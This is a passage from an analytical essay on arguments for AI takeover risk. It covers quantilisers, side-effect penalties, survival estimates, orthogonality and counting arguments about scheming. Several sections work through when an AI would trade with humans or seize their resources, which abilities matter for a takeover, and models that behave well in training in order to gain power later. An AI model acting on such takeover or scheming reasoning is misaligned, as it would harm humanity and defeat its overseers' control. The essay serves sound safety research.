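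Turner and Tadepalli analyse quantilisation alongside maximising and satisficing. A quantiliser's safety comes from its trusted distribution, and being content with less than the best isn't enough. In the example with end states A, B and C, a quantiliser whose trusted distribution gives all three equal probability, and which keeps the top third, always takes the best, so it goes to B or C as often as a maximiser does. If the trusted distribution gives B and C a combined probability of 0.01 per cent, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1 per cent (q = 0.01) goes there at most 1 per cent of the time.

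*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. You will very likely get a good one, even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. It then turns to the harder problem of where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, but a human would hardly ever come up with a superhuman cure for cancer, so a quantiliser based on human behaviour would hardly ever produce one either.

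Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He divides the designer's true reward into an explicit part, which the agent receives, and an implicit part, which it doesn't. If the implicit part is never positive, and human demonstrations lose at most k from it on average, then a quantiliser loses at most k/q. In that case, no other strategy offers a better guarantee. But if the implicit part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and pure imitation is the safest choice.

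Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. The agent that maximised the flawed reward leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though the pinball game was the only one for which the theory gave any guarantee.

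Developers may also be reluctant to give up so much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says weaker optimisation is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it limits the system's planning even where strong optimisation would be harmless.

### Charging the agent for side effects

Designers can instead leave the agent's optimisation alone and subtract a penalty for side effects from its reward. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent scores each action a as

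R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here R(a) is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing for one step. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them.

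Suppose the agent whose goal is ten paperclips could score 5 on its auxiliary goals. Buying a spare roll of wire lowers this to 4.9, while seizing a power station raises it to 50. If λ is 0.00003, the penalty for seizing the power station is 0.00135, which is more than the 0.00099 that extra certainty is worth, so the agent doesn't seize it. The penalty for buying the wire is only 0.000003. An agent with an open-ended goal is much harder to restrain in this way, because a λ big enough to outweigh 10²⁰ paperclips would also stop it from buying wire.

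The penalty has a known weakness: it measures only what the agent itself could achieve. The agent could build a second machine that makes and checks paperclips but doesn't follow the agent's orders. As long as the second machine leaves the agent about as capable as before, the agent incurs almost no penalty once the machine is built, and the machine itself incurs none.

The agent's behavior also depends on which comparison the penalty uses. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the robot has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step, as the formula above does, removes that incentive.

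### When does trade beat seizure?

People might also survive because they are useful. Waser's claim that trade is a convergent instrumental goal is one version of this idea. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also cite J. Storrs Hall, who argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically to get the gains from trade and comparative advantage.

Comparative advantage means that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an agent can make either 100 solar panels or 100 tonnes of steel in a day, while a human town can make either 1 panel or 10 tonnes of steel. If the agent buys 10 tonnes from the town for 5 panels, it gives up 5 panels instead of the 10 it could have made in the time it would need to make the steel. The town ends the day with 5 panels instead of 1.

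So the agent does better by trading with people than by ignoring them. But it might do better still by replacing them, since people use land and energy it could use for something else. That is why agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trade only while trade gets them more than force would.

The comparison also depends on how much the agent could lose. Suppose it makes 1,000 panels a day on its own land. Trading with the humans raises that to 1,010. Taking their land and filling it with machines would raise it to 1,060, but a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing. It therefore attacks only if its chance of winning is above 1,010 ÷ 1,060, or about 95 per cent. If a war would also permanently destroy factories that make 50 panels a day, the agent gains nothing by attacking even if it is sure to win.

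An agent that makes only 20 panels a day has much less to lose. It gets 30 from trade and 80 from a successful seizure, so if war does no damage, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 37.5 per cent. People would therefore have most to fear from an agent that could win a war while it still had little to lose.

### What a decisive advantage changes

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for an agent to take over the world. It raises the chance of winning to nearly 100 per cent and makes war damage negligible, so the agent in the example attacks for a gain of 50 panels, and the one with ten paperclips may attack for a gain of 0.00099. This fits Tarsney's finding that nearly absolute power tempts agents with almost any goal. The legal scholar John Danaher explains in an article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that even a minor error in the goal of an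 AI with such an advantage could make it fail catastrophically. If a weaker system had the same error, people would have a chance to notice and correct it.

*Superintelligence 8*, another part of the reading guide, lists the abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most in a takeover: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI might not need all of them at first, since one good at AI research might give itself social skills. But Bostrom defines these abilities relative to other agents nearby, so an AI that is very good at hacking has no great advantage if the defenders have equally good software.

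Grace doubts that intelligence alone would bring so much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what other people discovered and from the society around him. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them, so she argues that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. She also thinks we should compare AI systems with humans who have good AI tools, and that the income from an AI's work will probably go to its owners.

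These are good reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could take over quickly. They are weaker reasons to doubt that many systems working together could, as Grace accepts. She guesses that AI systems will easily be better than humans at coordinating and at learning from humanity's knowledge.

Present systems seem to be well short of a decisive advantage. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, also finds that progress is getting harder to measure. The best models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But when models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*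 (Newsroom America, 2026). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic found AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but mostly by assisting people.

### Do useful systems maximise anything?

Grace's main objection to P4 is that a system can pursue a goal without being anything like a maximiser. She calls such systems pseudo-agents, a term that covers every real agent, and places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A system that also controls the windows is further along, and one that upgrades your house, influences your culture and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees is near the other end.

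She thinks that many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end of the spectrum. A system made of a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North" might tidy a house reliably. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more like a maximiser unless some of its rules led it to change itself. An AI working for Walmart might plan and forecast like a good executive without ever considering nanotechnology that manipulates people's brains.

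Grace argues that economic pressure, one of the usual reasons for expecting more zealous systems, also works against them. People want systems that achieve results without constant supervision, but they don't want destructive side effects, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument claims, customers have a reason to buy something milder. Grace admits that economic pressure may still lead to systems that are more zealous than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

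An agent that corrects its own inconsistencies might not become a maximiser either. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects such failures are rarer than improvements, but she doesn't know.

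One reply is that an agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. Grace herself says that humans may not be far along the spectrum of goal-directedness but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, once among the most common birds in North America, without consistently maximising anything. Grace answers that nobody has measured how goal-directed an agent must be to cause a disaster, or how strongly training and markets push systems to become more goal-directed.

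Another reply is that people will want AI to do some jobs that a system made of reflexes can't do. By Grace's own account, such a system won't find new routes to its goal or pursue it reliably in unfamiliar circumstances. That is acceptable for tidying a house, but a company that wants new drugs or new kinds of computer chip needs a system that searches for plans nobody has thought of. The search could still be limited to chemistry or chip design, as long as the system didn't also look for ways to get more money and computers for its research.

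Defenders of the argument can add that even if most systems were mild, a single zealous one could still cause a catastrophe. That is true if the zealous system has a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, it has to overcome humans and all the milder systems working for them, which lowers its chance of winning and makes trade more attractive.

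## Would a slight concern for humans be enough?

P2 requires that the agent's goal give no weight to human existence. But a goal could give it a little weight, and that might be enough for a powerful agent to spare people. Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about this in 2023, in the comments on two of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

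In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would burn the biosphere for energy or enclose the Sun and let the Earth freeze. Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on this, and guessed that killing everyone would give a powerful AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

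### The price of sunlight

The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is its radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the Sun's light covers a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

r² ÷ 4d² = 6,370² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. (This is about ten times the earlier figure for land, because it includes the oceans and the light that never reaches the ground.)

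Suppose an agent's utility is its share of the Sun's output, plus a weight w if humans are alive. If it takes all the light, everyone dies and its utility is 1. If it leaves the light that reaches Earth, humans live and its utility is 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w. It therefore spares the Earth if w is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the threshold in Theorem 3 with w as Δ.

The agent could give up even less if it kept people alive without preserving the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing food would take more.

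### Delay, rivals and resistance

Delay may be a bigger sacrifice for an AI that spares humans than lost sunlight. Christiano thought that rapid industrial growth would probably wreck the human habitat long before anyone enclosed the Sun, so an AI that wanted people to live would have to build more slowly or protect them first. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also expects a delay of less than a month. He estimates that AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

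How much an agent gives up by losing a month depends on how patient it is and who else is around. The table assumes an agent that can collect the Sun's output for the next five billion years. The first row counts only the sunlight the agent gives up, and each later row adds one complication.

| Complication | w must be more than about |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| One month's delay, for a patient agent | 4.7 parts in 10 billion |
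| A 1 in 10,000 chance that surviving humans defeat it | 1 part in 10,000 |
| One month's delay, for an agent that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year | 1 part in 240 |
| A month's delay that lets a rival take half the Sun's output | 1 part in 2 |

A weight of one in a million is enough in the top two rows but too small in the others. This is why Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' delay would barely reduce what AI systems get as a group, but it could make one of them lose most of its share.

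Soares and Christiano disagreed about how much risk surviving humans would pose. Soares thought an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them closely enough to stop them building a rival. Christiano answered that an advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter noted that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

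*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly allows that an AI could either remove humanity's ability to build competitors or become so strong that no new superintelligence could inconvenience it. An AI that strong has much less reason to kill, but it might have to pass through a weaker stage first. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* doubted that a "sliver of kindness" would survive that stage. He asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat.

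### Zero and nearly zero

In 2024 Yudkowsky replied to people who thought that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that isn't a reason for him to do it. There are also far more ways to spend $77 than he has money for, so even if he spent his money at random, he would be unlikely to choose any particular one.

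In the model above, this is the case where w is 0, so the AI would give up nothing for humans. Yudkowsky's reply therefore defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't show that w is 0. Soares likewise said that his post covered only what an indifferent AI would do, and that he needed a separate argument to show that AIs would be indifferent.

Even if exact indifference is very unlikely, an agent may not care enough about humans to leave them the sunlight. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.001 and 0.001. The chance that it is exactly 0 is nil, because 0 is a single point among infinitely many, but the chance that it is high enough for the agent to leave the sunlight is only about a half. In nearly all the other cases w is negative, and the agent would give up resources to get rid of people. The probability also need not be spread evenly. An agent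 that wants only digits of pi gives humans a weight of exactly 0, and if many agents are like that, 0 is a common value. The difficulty of choosing a measure over goals applies to weights too.

Christiano relied on a different argument, about how minds form preferences. He thought the process was messy and that there were many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict each other. Christiano thought this list supported his own view, because if ten separate things each make a species somewhat kinder, other minds will probably have some of them, or others that work as well. He found one disanalogy compelling, that evolution shaped human motives while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training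 an AI as it becomes smarter. But he thought this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

### A small share of a vast fortune

Caring slightly about something doesn't always mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. This shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

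The same reader imagined that an AI would have to give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve the Earth. Suppose the AI values living humans as much as the Sun's entire output. It would give up the sunlight that reaches the Earth to keep them alive, because that is only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. But a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, so the AI would let people die rather than give up the galaxy, even though the galaxy is only a billionth of its resources.

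Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on something, however much one has. He thinks people have this kind of concern, and suggests that even a fairly committed utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. However, he accepted that an agent that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep the humans who are using some of it. P1 describes this sort of agent, so his case for human survival partly depends on AIs having other sorts of preferences.

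### Concern for what?

Soares also argued that an AI could care about something to do with humans and still not keep us alive. He said he would spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight concern for humans might likewise use the Earth for improved versions of them. If it valued today's people at one millionth and the improved versions at two millionths, it would replace us, even though one millionth is over 2,000 times the share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth.

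Even an AI that wanted to satisfy people's existing preferences would have to interpret them. Soares asked whether such an AI would let a baby grow up, and what would happen to people who made careless wishes. He thought most ways of caring about weak agents' preferences would leave us dead or unrecognisable if a superintelligence took them to extremes.

Christiano answered that people who care about cows care about what actual cows want, not just about having cow-shaped things in the world. If the creatures you were trying to help hated your plan, you would normally try another. He didn't think this required a perfect theory of the creatures' interests, since ordinary respect for autonomy would be enough to avoid killing them.

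Christiano's answer depends on the AI caring about particular individuals, which even kind people don't always do. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* said he would spend a large part of his own money to end factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Another asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, and thought he might prefer death to the combination. Christiano agreed that an AI's concern for humans could easily conflict with what they want. He denied only that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms.

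By the end of the exchange, Soares gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

### Payment from far away

An AI might also spare humans because somebody else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who cared about us and would offer it something in exchange for us. Some writers take seriously "acausal" trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons.

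A related proposal is to make the AI uncertain whether it is being tested. Christiano suggested that a civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward the ones that behave kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is in such a simulation, and the reward for sparing people is worth 1 per cent of everything it could otherwise get. Sparing them is then worth

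0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

which is about 22 times the price of the sunlight. This could work on an agent whose w is 0, because the agent is being paid in something it already wants.

Soares objected that somebody has to provide the reward for sparing humans, and that possible benefactors have countless other uses for their resources, such as giant gold obelisks, which they might prefer to a star system for humans. An AI that considered every conceivable test would also have to include tests that reward it for something else. The AI has reason to spare humans only if tests that reward doing so are more likely, or offer larger rewards, than tests that reward incompatible behaviour.

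Aliens who wanted to buy humans from an AI might not need them alive. Soares accepted that an AI could plausibly scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later found a buyer for the scans. He thought most people would call this death, but he was partly persuaded that not mentioning the possibility could mislead them. Greenblatt estimates that storing people as computer emulations might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources. That is less than keeping their bodies alive would take, so a buyer who wanted living humans would have to offer more.

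### Estimates of survival

Greenblatt's notes contain one of the few detailed estimates of what would happen after misaligned AIs took over. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and slower growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent.

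He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, and about 5 for extinction during the takeover itself. His total is about 25 per cent, with about half of all living people dying on average. He counts drastic changes to a person's mind without informed consent as death. These are rough guesses, and he calls the topic very speculative.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader who accepted most of the reasoning put that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent, mainly because of possible trade with aliens. Using that estimate lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

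*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic about survival. It compares an AI trained on human writing to humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The humans probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them required few resources. On this view, humanity would survive but never regain control of its future.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects many more deaths than Greenblatt does, about 89 per cent of humanity on average if AIs take over. He thinks people would fight back once they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because an AI could deliberately keep a certain number of people alive. His point about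 resistance is stronger, since an AI with only a slight concern for humans may not be willing to risk losing a war to spare them, even though it would readily leave them some sunlight.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the tradeoffs so carefully. He writes that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in that condition might kill everyone even if sparing them would serve its goals better.

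## Are the goals of trained systems like a random draw?

Gallow and Tarsney model agents whose desires are drawn at random, and Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every permuted version of a reward function. Developers instead build AI systems by taking a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and adjusting those numbers until the network does well on examples and tasks they choose. If this process makes some goals more likely than others, the share of possible goals that leave humans out may be a poor guide to the goals of real systems.

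### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can't settle whether the goals of trained systems are like a random draw, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Similarly, a cake recipe could call for a kilogram of salt, but it is unlikely to, because people who write recipes want the cake to be eaten. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown.

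Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for this risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would have more general intelligence than they do and so outthink them in virtually every area. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two combine into a valid argument.

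They then try to repair the argument by using a single notion of intelligence throughout. If that notion is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing and stop, and a machine that surpassed people at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. If it is instrumental intelligence, they find it hard to see where the danger comes from. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it has no information about the world outside the board, and they ask how such a program would ever come to take anything else into account.

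The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he explains that a paperclip maximiser could consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it would judge the change by its present goal and so would nearly always refuse. His exception is a case where an even more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser unless it changes its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch at once, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

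Müller and Cannon also ask why a superintelligent Go player would realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that killing everyone has negative utility, all else being equal. Häggström answers that to an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false, and more intelligence should make the agent less likely to believe it. He takes more seriously the possibility that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's goals, and leaves some questions about it unsettled.

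Häggström's defence depends partly on how he defines a goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the AI couldn't work out that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström replied that if it did so and switched, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. The goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This protects the thesis, but a definition can't establish how many real systems would have goals that allow such a switch.

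In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and have no wish to act on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goals but might have no motive to. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise (although hunger strikers override the drive for food).

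Dung also discusses a different kind of objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a system that learned enough to be superintelligent would normally acquire moral abilities too. This is a claim about what is likely, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Dung replies that having moral abilities is not the same as being motivated to act on them.

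Some philosophers think moral internalism closes that gap. On this view, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted internalism or leaned towards it. If it is true, a machine that knew the moral truth would seem bound to act on it. But internalism is a theory about what counts as a moral judgement, so it wouldn't protect people from a machine that merely says killing is wrong. If such a machine killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

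Dung also has some evidence from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, even one that leads it to circle in a video game collecting points. Skill and goal therefore seem to be independent in practice. However, Dung assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, an assumption Turner came to reject. He also leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks under an arbitrary reward function. A system that has to learn medicine, law and negotiation may need rewards that depend on what people want.

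### The parallel with overfitting

If training doesn't guarantee good goals, one might expect bad ones because there are so many of them. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument of this kind in a report on scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score as highly. The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are "more" possible schemers.

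*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that an argument of the same form would also show that trained networks almost always overfit, doing well on their training examples and badly on everything else. That conclusion is false. The paper's example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 training problems right can give any answers to the rest, so if training picked such a function at random, it would get only about 5,000 of the rest right, or one in 20,000. But real networks do learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

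Networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to do well on one set of examples and badly on another. These networks were nearly perfect on the first set but got less than 53 per cent of new examples right, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5 per cent. Many of the bad networks had adjustable numbers similar to those of the good one, yet ordinary training didn't settle on them.

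Belrose and Pope think the mistake in both arguments is to assume that every possibility is equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any. This is the problem of choosing a measure again. They point out that a die lands on each face equally often because people make it to do so, and that it hardly ever lands on a corner, although that is also possible.

They conclude that the probability of scheming arising without anyone intending it is very low, perhaps 0.1 per cent. The parallel with overfitting can't justify a figure that low, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. To support the figure, they rely on brief remarks about how networks learn. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

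### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts the wrong things. He argued that if data points lie on a line, a huge number of programs can represent that line, because the shortest one leaves the rest of the available memory free to hold anything. These programs are missed if learning the line is counted as only one possibility, while memorising the points is counted as a huge number because the outputs everywhere else can vary.

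Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. If the rule for the line takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised points takes up 500 bits, only 2⁵⁰⁰ programs contain the table, even if the spare bits determine what the program does with new points. Programs with the rule outnumber those with the table by about 10¹²⁰ to one. If we count programs this way, we should expect neural networks to generalise, so the fact that they do is no evidence against this way of counting.

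The same method can favour schemers, but the result depends on how many bits scheming itself takes. Another commenter compared the single goal "helpfulness" with the many other words that could replace it, beginning with "aardvark" and "abacus". If helpfulness takes 30 bits to specify, and a schemer's goal can be anything, there are about a billion schemers for every helpful program. But a schemer also has to understand its training, plan far ahead and keep up a pretence. If specifying those abilities takes 40 more bits, helpful programs outnumber schemers by about 1,000 to one.

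Much of the disagreement is about whether training resembles a random draw. The commenter would leave out the 40 bits, because a powerful general AI would need most of that machinery for its work anyway. He accepted that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. A system that can't scheme can score well only by having a goal close to the task, or at least by behaving as if it did. Even a system that can scheme may take longer to compute its answers, because it has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and training might favour a faster system.

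Belrose and Pope doubt that we can learn anything about neural networks by counting programs on an idealised computer. Hubinger said he had used such programs only because they are simple to reason about, and that his assumptions could well be wrong. He would happily count settings of a network's adjustable numbers instead, but he doesn't think anyone understands those well enough. So both sides accept that a useful count has to weight goals by how readily training produces them, but neither has one.

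Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, for people who don't know what training favours. Suppose all you know about Bob's dinner is that he ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and 100 Mexican ones. You could reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, wouldn't give you much reason to change your mind. Having seen him cross another city to find a Mexican restaurant would give you a better reason. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the failure to overfit is evidence against scheming only if we can say what training prefers about networks that generalise, and show that schemers lack it.

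### Near misses

Training sometimes produces a goal that nobody intended. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. Astronomically many stranger goals would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

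Thorstad describes two similar cases. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where there were many, and then stripped places that had fewer. Each agent pursued something that had accompanied success during training, so these mistakes look nothing like random draws from all possible goals.

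That is reassuring only if the intended goal was good for people. Neither running to the right nor collecting the coin gives any weight to human existence. If developers train a system for a narrow task, P2 can be true of it even if training succeeds perfectly. But when a system is trained on human writing and people's judgements of its answers, the intended goal includes what people want, and a goal close to the intended one may include much of it too. Grace and Yudkowsky disagreed about how close it has to be.

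In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, its author compares training to evolution, much as Gyges did. He says nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that won't kill us, and he doesn't claim that training is such a process.

His main critic in those comments thought that counting does provide some evidence. He illustrated his view with what he said were just the first figures that came to mind. A superintelligent network with random settings would have almost no chance of being friendly, one built on a model trained on human text might have a 20 per cent chance, and further training might raise that to 50 per cent. These figures are rough, but they suggest that even a defender of counting expected training to make a large difference.

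### Strange preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the goals of trained systems to be a random draw either. In the online supplement to their book, they write that an AI would steer towards something other than its training target because "there are many ways to perform well in training". They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants but didn't make leaving descendants their only goal. People enjoy food, sex and company, and many use contraception. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites South Korea, where women now have an average of 0.78 children.

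*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the book, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. Their analogy to evolution does show that a powerful selection process can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for. But human desires are related to reproduction, so they also look like near misses. The more troubling part of the analogy is that these desires served reproduction well until people invented contraception, and a powerful AI would also have options that it never had in training.

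According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI with all sorts of strange preferences would probably have at least one that factories or other large-scale infrastructure would serve. Suppose it has 100 preferences, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one that never runs out of uses for more factories. The chance that at least one of them is like that is

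1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 per cent. This supports P3 without any claim about most goals, since a single insatiable preference is enough to give the AI a use for whatever people need.

The same calculation applies to preferences that favour humans. If each preference has a 5 per cent chance of including some concern for living humans, the AI is just as likely to have at least one that does. The outcome then depends on how strong the two preferences are and how much they conflict, as it did for an agent with a slight concern for humans. The calculation also assumes that the preferences are independent, which is unlikely in a trained system because they all come from the same data and rewards.

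### Understanding people and caring about them

Thorstad thinks modern AI systems are unlikely to go as badly wrong as the argument requires. He wouldn't be surprised by some misalignment, but he wants a reason to expect failures as severe as catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned, but it wouldn't put anyone in danger.

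One of his examples comes from Stuart Russell, who imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad thinks this was a natural worry when people expected to write goals into machines as simple formulas. Language models, which learn from human text, understand what people mean by such requests. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He expects errors to become rarer and less extreme as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

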